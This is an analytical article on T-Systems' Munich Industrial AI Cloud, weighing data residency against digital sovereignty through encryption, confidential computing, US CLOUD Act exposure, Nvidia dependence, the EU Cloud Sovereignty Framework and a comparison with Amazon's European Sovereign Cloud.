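Deutsche Telekom promotes the Munich cloud for its location as well as its speed. The company says that customers' data never leave Germany and that European employees administer them, according to *Quantum leap in German AI* (2026), an article on deutschland.de. Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing Digitale Souveränität* ("Media briefing on digital sovereignty") cites a 2026 survey by the industry association Bitkom in which 85 percent of companies called Germany too dependent on American cloud providers. In the same survey, 37 percent said they would accept drawbacks such as higher costs or fewer functions for a cloud run only in Germany and specially protected from foreign access.

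Data residency means a provider stores and processes data in a stated place. Digital sovereignty is a broader claim about who controls the data, the operation and the technology. The evidence for data residency in Munich is much stronger than for digital sovereignty.

### Designs, process data and trained models

Maier-Wagenmann (2026), who sells T-Systems' cloud services to manufacturers, writes in *Smarter manufacturing in the sovereign cloud* that theft of design files is a major risk for them. A car's shape is secret only until the car goes on sale. Welding temperatures and paint recipes can stay valuable for longer, because a competitor can scan the finished car but can't see the settings of the machines that built it.

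Trained models need protection too. A surrogate network with 28 million parameters, like the one in PhysicsX's March tests, takes up about 112 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit line in about a second, then use it to search for better designs without paying for the solver runs that produced its training data.

T-Systems advertises the cloud as fully compliant with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. GDPR compliance gives a manufacturer little assurance about its designs, because the law covers only information about identifiable people. It applies to an engineer's login or a video that shows a worker's face, but not to the shape of a bracket. T-Systems' *Supplementary Terms and Conditions for Commissioned Processing (ErgB-AV) for Open Telekom Cloud* (2025), the data-processing contract for the service now called T Cloud Public, also concerns personal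 data.

Other laws matter more for designs. Under Germany's Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if it isn't generally known, it has value because of that, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. So a manufacturer that puts designs on a badly protected server can lose its legal claim as well as the data. The owner of a stolen secret can sue, but a court can't make the information secret again.

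The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data in the cloud. Providers must take adequate measures to stop foreign governments from obtaining this data where disclosure would break EU or member state law, and must publish a description of those measures. Customers who want to leave have to give no more than two months' notice and normally have 30 days to move their data.

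The NIS2 directive, which Germany put into national law in December 2025, sets cybersecurity rules for cloud providers and many manufacturers, including larger makers of vehicles and machinery. Companies it covers must manage the risks from their suppliers and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. A manufacturer covered by the rules must still meet them itself when it rents servers in Munich.

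The server's location has the most direct legal effect on export-controlled designs. Under EU rules, sending plans for certain aircraft parts to a server outside the EU can count as an export and require a licence. Storing the plans on a German server avoids this if nobody outside the EU has access to them.

### Commitments and slogans

T-Systems makes its clearest commitments about where it processes data and which law applies. It says on its product page that it processes data in a German data centre under German and European law, and its *Industrial AI Cloud with SAP* promises "guaranteed data residency in Germany". A customer can write these commitments into a contract and check them.

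Other statements are too vague to check. In its November 2025 flyer, T-Systems promises "maximum sovereignty" and lists two Nvidia products as the included software. T-Systems Austria says in a medianet advertorial, *Souveräne KI für Europa's Unternehmen* ("Sovereign AI for Europe's companies", 2026), that customers avoid dependence on the big American cloud providers. That is true of the operator, but the chips are American. SAP and Deutsche Telekom "guarantee the highest standards" for their joint Deutschland-Stack without naming any standard.

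Deutsche Telekom has published much more detail about T Cloud Public, its general cloud service, than about the Industrial AI Cloud. That detail appears in *Switching your cloud provider*, a notice required by the Data Act. The table compares the two services.

| Point | Munich cloud | T Cloud Public |
|---|---|---|
| Place of processing | Germany | Only in the EU |
| Staff access | "European employees", not defined | Permissions by role, continuous monitoring of privileged access |
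| Encryption keys | No details on the product page | Customers can encrypt data; root keys stay in the provider's hardware |
| Support from abroad | No details on the product page | No customer data processed outside the EU |
| Security certificate | "BSI and ISO", no certificate named | C5 |

The notice covers only T Cloud Public, though T-Systems may apply the same rules in Munich. A manufacturer should ask for the equivalent document for the Industrial AI Cloud before uploading sensitive data.

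The C5 certificate needs the same check. C5 is a set of cloud security criteria from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, and an auditor examines a service against them and issues a report. A Type 1 report assesses whether the safeguards are well designed on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. Because the Munich cloud opened in February 2026, a Type 2 report on a full year of operation can't appear before February 2027.

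Langkamp's *Hyperscaler Power with European Sovereignty* attributes C5 to T Cloud Public. T-Systems writes only that the Munich platform is "certified according to BSI and ISO". That could mean C5, IT-Grundschutz (another BSI scheme), or the international security standard ISO 27001. The certificate could also cover the building or the company rather than the cloud service. The difference matters to hospitals because German law generally requires a C5 Type 2 report for health data in the cloud. Carmakers usually ask for TISAX, their industry's security assessment, which can include prototype protection.

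### A design file from upload to deletion

If a carmaker sends the 3D design of an unreleased car to Munich, encryption protects the file on the way, so someone who taps the fibre-optic cable can't read it. Attackers are more likely to steal an engineer's password and use it to log in. A second login step, such as a code from a security key, makes this harder.

The file is then stored. If T-Systems encrypts the disks, a thief who steals one can't read it, but anyone who can use the key still can. Maier-Wagenmann names two ways to give the manufacturer more control. With "Bring Your Own Key", the manufacturer creates the key but gives the provider a copy, which the provider can use to decrypt stored files. "Hold Your Own Key" prevents the provider from decrypting them by itself, because the key stays in the manufacturer's own system.

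Maier-Wagenmann presents both as part of T-Systems' general approach and doesn't say whether they are available in Munich. They also differ from the standard arrangement at T Cloud Public, where the root keys always stay in the provider's hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. Customers who leave can't take their keys, so they have to decrypt their data and encrypt it again elsewhere.

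During the simulation, the solver needs the car's real coordinates, so the server normally decrypts the file into its memory. The separate clusters should keep other customers out, but an administrator with full control of the server could in principle copy the memory, and so could an attacker who had taken over the administrator's account. T Cloud Public states that "Telekom cannot access customer content", but the safeguards it lists are mainly permissions, monitoring and confidentiality duties. These make misuse difficult and easier to detect, but not technically impossible.

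Data could most easily leave Germany during technical support. If a GPU crashes, T-Systems may need help from Nvidia, and a full copy of the GPU's memory could contain much of the car's shape. It is unclear who may see that copy, because "European employees" could mean EU citizens, people working in Europe or staff of a European company, and the phrase covers only T-Systems' side. A contract could require T-Systems to remove customer data from error reports, get approval before any outside specialist connects, and record the session.

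When the carmaker deletes the file, the storage system usually marks the space as free and overwrites it later. Backups may also contain copies. The most reliable way to erase the file is to encrypt every copy from the start and then destroy the key, which makes all of them unreadable at once. T-Systems also has to make sure that faulty disks don't go back to their manufacturer with readable data.

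A customer that changes provider has to move its data out. At T Cloud Public, customers apply at least 30 days in advance, then have 30 days to move and pay nothing for the outgoing traffic. A one-gigabit-per-second line can carry about 324 terabytes in that time, or roughly 400 airflow results of 800 gigabytes each. A manufacturer with a larger archive would need a faster line or have to choose which results to keep.

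### Encryption during computation

Confidential computing closes much of the gap that opens when the server decrypts a file. It works in four steps:

1. The server's processor creates a protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The GPU sets up a protected area of its own.
2. The chips measure the software in these areas and sign the result with keys that their manufacturers built in.
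3. The manufacturer's own computer checks the signatures. If the software is the expected version, it releases the key to the design file.
4. The solver decrypts the file inside the protected area. An administrator can stop the job but can't read its contents.

The check in step 3 is called attestation. Without it, an administrator could run a fake protected area and ask for the key.

Nvidia's B200 GPUs and the Intel processors in the DGX B200 both support confidential computing, and the B200 can also encrypt the links between GPUs. But T-Systems would have to set up confidential computing and offer it as a service, and neither the product page nor the flyer lists it, so a manufacturer can't assume it is available.

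Encryption should slow a long simulation only slightly, because the delay arises mainly when data moves between the processor and the GPUs. If encryption lengthened the transfer of a 200-gigabyte model from 4 seconds to 40, for example, a five-and-a-half-hour simulation would take only about 0.2 percent longer. A job that constantly moves data back and forth would slow down more.

With confidential computing, a German manufacturer can rely less on administrators at T-Systems, the German operator, to protect its designs. But it depends more on Intel and Nvidia, the two American companies whose chips produce the signatures. The method also can't stop an attacker who logs in with the engineer's password.

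### When the US CLOUD Act reaches a provider

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 extended the Stored Communications Act so that US authorities can order a cloud provider to hand over data stored abroad. The order works only if a US court has jurisdiction over the provider and the provider has "possession, custody, or control" of the data. The law's purpose is to help investigate serious crime, according to *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, an analysis by the international law firm CMS.

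Deutsche Telekom uses the act to argue against American providers. T Cloud Public's *Who controls Europe's data?* suggests that "a short phone call" could be enough for US authorities to get a company's data. That is an exaggeration, because the authorities need a warrant from a judge and evidence that makes a crime probable to obtain recent content under the Stored Communications Act.

The underlying concern is still sound. A legal opinion that the University of Cologne wrote for Germany's interior ministry in early 2025 concludes that a server's location offers no protection if a US company can obtain the data. An American parent company can usually give orders to its German subsidiary, so US courts can require the parent to get the subsidiary's data.

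Deutsche Telekom is a German company that owns a majority of T-Mobile US, an American one. A subsidiary can't order its parent to hand over data, so a demand to T-Mobile US would reach files in Munich only if T-Mobile US staff could retrieve them.

US authorities could also send the order directly to Deutsche Telekom or T-Systems, which raises the question of whether US courts have jurisdiction over them. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), a case discussed by Universität zu Köln, the US Supreme Court rejected general jurisdiction over the German carmaker, which would have allowed lawsuits in California on any subject, even though a Daimler subsidiary sold its cars there. By the same reasoning, owning T-Mobile US would not by itself expose Deutsche Telekom to every kind of US claim.

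The second case, *Plixer v. Scrutinizer* (2018), concerned specific jurisdiction, which covers only disputes connected with a company's business in the United States. Scrutinizer was a German software company with no American office, but it had an English-language website and 156 US customers. A federal appeals court decided that this was enough for jurisdiction. T-Systems advertises the Industrial AI Cloud on the US version of its website, so an American customer could create a similar connection. A German truck maker's designs would have much less to do with T-Systems' US business, so they would be harder for a US court to reach.

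If a US court accepted jurisdiction, Deutsche Telekom would find an order hard to ignore, because it earns most of its revenue in the United States. German law would not automatically protect it either. In a 1968 case, a US court ordered a bank to produce records held in Germany even though this could expose the bank to civil claims there. The court noted that German law didn't make the disclosure a crime. Some disclosures of trade secrets are crimes in Germany, so a court might weigh a case about design files differently.

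Intelligence law is less predictable. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies obtain data about foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. According to an opinion from Universität zu Köln, it is clear that the law generally covers a US provider's foreign subsidiaries, but less clear that it covers a foreign parent. Datenschutzkonferenz (2022), the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, warns that once a company counts as a provider, agencies can demand data beyond that one service. This risk matters more to a drone maker such as Quantum Systems than to a maker of brackets. When the Cologne opinion was written, Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026 unless Congress renewed it, so customers should check its current form.

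Lawyers disagree about how serious these risks are. The Swiss Federal Administration's *Bericht zum US Cloud Act* ("Report on the US CLOUD Act") describes the law as aimed at providers based in the United States, which would exclude Deutsche Telekom. CMS uses the broader phrase "with US connections", which could include it. According to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*, the lawyers Stefan Hessel, Christina Ziegler-Kiefer and Moritz Schneider argue that an abstract risk of US access doesn't make a provider unreliable under data protection law. They were writing about Microsoft 365, whose parent company is American, so their argument applies even more strongly to T-Systems. But it concerns personal data, and a manufacturer may consider the risk to its designs too high even if the law allows it to use the provider.

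Deutsche Telekom replies that German and EU law apply to T Cloud Public's infrastructure. Langkamp goes further and promises data centres "strictly protected against access by third countries". Neither statement mentions T-Mobile US, and a company can be subject to both German and American law. US authorities would have a much harder time obtaining a German customer's files in Munich than files held by an American provider, but an absolute guarantee is difficult to justify because Deutsche Telekom has a US business.

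American software in the data centre doesn't by itself change this. Nvidia's scheduler assigns the GPU that processes a file, but that alone doesn't enable Nvidia to hand the file over. The CLOUD Act could become relevant if Nvidia had remote access or received a copy of the memory for support. The risk is also greater for requests to closed language models, because T-Systems forwards them to Microsoft or Google.

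Encryption would also help, because a provider that can't decrypt the data probably lacks the control that the law requires, according to the Universität zu Köln opinion. But the opinion warns that if a provider regularly receives US orders, a court might punish it for locking itself out of data it had a duty to preserve. Executive Order 12333 also allows US intelligence agencies to collect data abroad without the provider's help, for example by exploiting security flaws. Protection against this has to come from good technical security rather than a contract.

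### Dependence on Nvidia

A German operator can keep American authorities away from the data and still depend on Nvidia, an American company, for the chips and much of the software.

The US government keeps some power over the chips after delivery because American export rules still apply to them. Moving a B200 from Munich to China, for example, would require a US licence. Germany has had easy access so far, but the rules can change quickly. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on AI chip exports to most countries, exempting Germany and 17 other close partners, and it withdrew the plan that May.

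A future export ban wouldn't switch off the installed GPUs, but it could stop expansions and replacements. If 5 percent of 10,000 GPUs failed each year and T-Systems couldn't replace them, about 8,600 would be left after three years. Software could become a problem sooner. Without updates, T-Systems couldn't fix newly discovered security flaws in Nvidia's drivers, and new AI models might not run. Nvidia also sells its AI Enterprise software by subscription, so the right to use it depends on renewal. T-Systems could replace some of the software with open-source programs, but many customers' own programs would still depend on Nvidia's CUDA-X libraries.

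Deutsche Telekom acknowledges the dependence. Höttges said in September 2026 that sovereignty "means control", and he rejected protectionism. In its briefing, Deutsche Telekom argues that no company can control all its chips, models and software, and that customers should know their dependencies and be able to change provider. In the Bitkom survey, 43 percent of companies said there was no equivalent European cloud for their needs, and 59 percent named dependence on their current cloud provider as the biggest obstacle to changing.

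German ministers made a similar case for partnership. At the presentation in November 2025, Wildberger, the digital minister, said that Germany could develop its own skills only through open exchange and "not by isolating ourselves", according to Deutsche Telekom. The strongest argument for this view is that a manufacturer that waited for a European chip as fast as the B200 would fall behind competitors that train their models now. But a partnership is less equal when the chipmaker can find other customers and its partner has no comparable supplier. Hendrik Wüst, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, warned in September 2026 that one-sided dependence endangers the state's ability to act.

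Sparxity, the Dresden start-up whose chips are to join Nvidia's in Munich, was formerly called SpiNNcloud and has raised $90 million in total, according to *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its chips are meant for neural networks in which most numbers are zero at any moment. Multiplications by zero add nothing to the result, so the chips skip them. If 19 out of 20 numbers are zero, the chips can in principle skip 95 percent of the multiplications.

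Evertiq's *Sparxity closes Series A, bringing total funding to $90 million* (2026) reports a target of up to 44 times faster inference in extremely sparse models. The chips are still in development, and the speedup would not apply to a network with few zeros. The chips also would not replace Nvidia's GPUs for airflow simulation or for training large models. The Bayerische Staatszeitung gives no number of chips or delivery date, so for now the plan does little to reduce the dependence.

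### The European Commission's sovereignty criteria

In October 2025 the European Commission published its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, a scoring system for its own cloud purchases. It uses eight weighted criteria. The table applies these criteria to the Munich cloud. The assessments are estimates based on the evidence above, not an official rating.

| Criterion | Weight | The Munich cloud |
|---|---|---|
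| Strategic: ownership and financing | 15% | Strong on ownership, though Nvidia reportedly pays for the chips |
| Legal: applicable law and foreign access | 10% | Fairly strong, with some exposure through the US business |
| Data and AI: location and control of data | 10% | Strong on location, unclear on keys |
| Operational: ability to run the service independently | 15% | German operator, but dependent on Nvidia for updates |
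| Supply chain: origin of hardware and software | 20% | Weak |
| Technology: openness and ease of replacement | 15% | Mixed, with open-source Kubernetes but closed Nvidia software |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Unclear without a named certificate |
| Environment | 5% | Strong, with renewable electricity and river cooling |

The total is a weighted average:

score = sum of (share of points achieved × weight)

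A cloud that scored zero on supply chain and full marks on everything else would still score 80 percent overall. The Commission can therefore also set a minimum level, from 0 to 4, for each criterion. At level 2, which fits the Munich cloud best, EU law is enforceable but important foreign dependencies remain. Level 4 requires full EU control with no critical foreign dependencies, so no cloud built on Nvidia chips can reach it for supply chain.

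### Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud

Amazon Web Services, the largest American cloud provider, opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Like the Munich cloud, it keeps customers' data in Germany.

| Point | Munich cloud | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | T-Systems | German companies owned by Amazon |
| Ultimate parent | Deutsche Telekom, Germany | Amazon, United States |
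| Exposure to the CLOUD Act | Limited, through US business | Direct, through the parent company |
| Staff | "European employees" | EU residents, with a gradual change to EU citizens |
| Administrator access to running jobs | No technical barrier described on the product page | Amazon's Nitro server design gives its staff no way to log in to customers' virtual servers |
| If the link to the US is cut | No plan described on the product page | Designed to keep running, with a copy of the source code in Europe |
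| Main chip designers | Nvidia | Amazon, Nvidia and other US companies |

The Munich cloud has a clear advantage in ownership. Amazon can separate its European staff and systems from the rest of the company, but a US court could still order the parent company to obtain data it can control. Amazon's technical barriers may limit what it can hand over, and customers can add their own encryption.

Amazon is more specific than T-Systems about who may operate the service and what happens in a crisis. T-Systems could match much of this without changing its hardware, by naming its certificates, defining "European employees" and offering confidential computing with keys that the customer holds. For now, a manufacturer worried mainly about American courts has good reason to prefer Munich, but Amazon has published more safeguards against a dishonest administrator.
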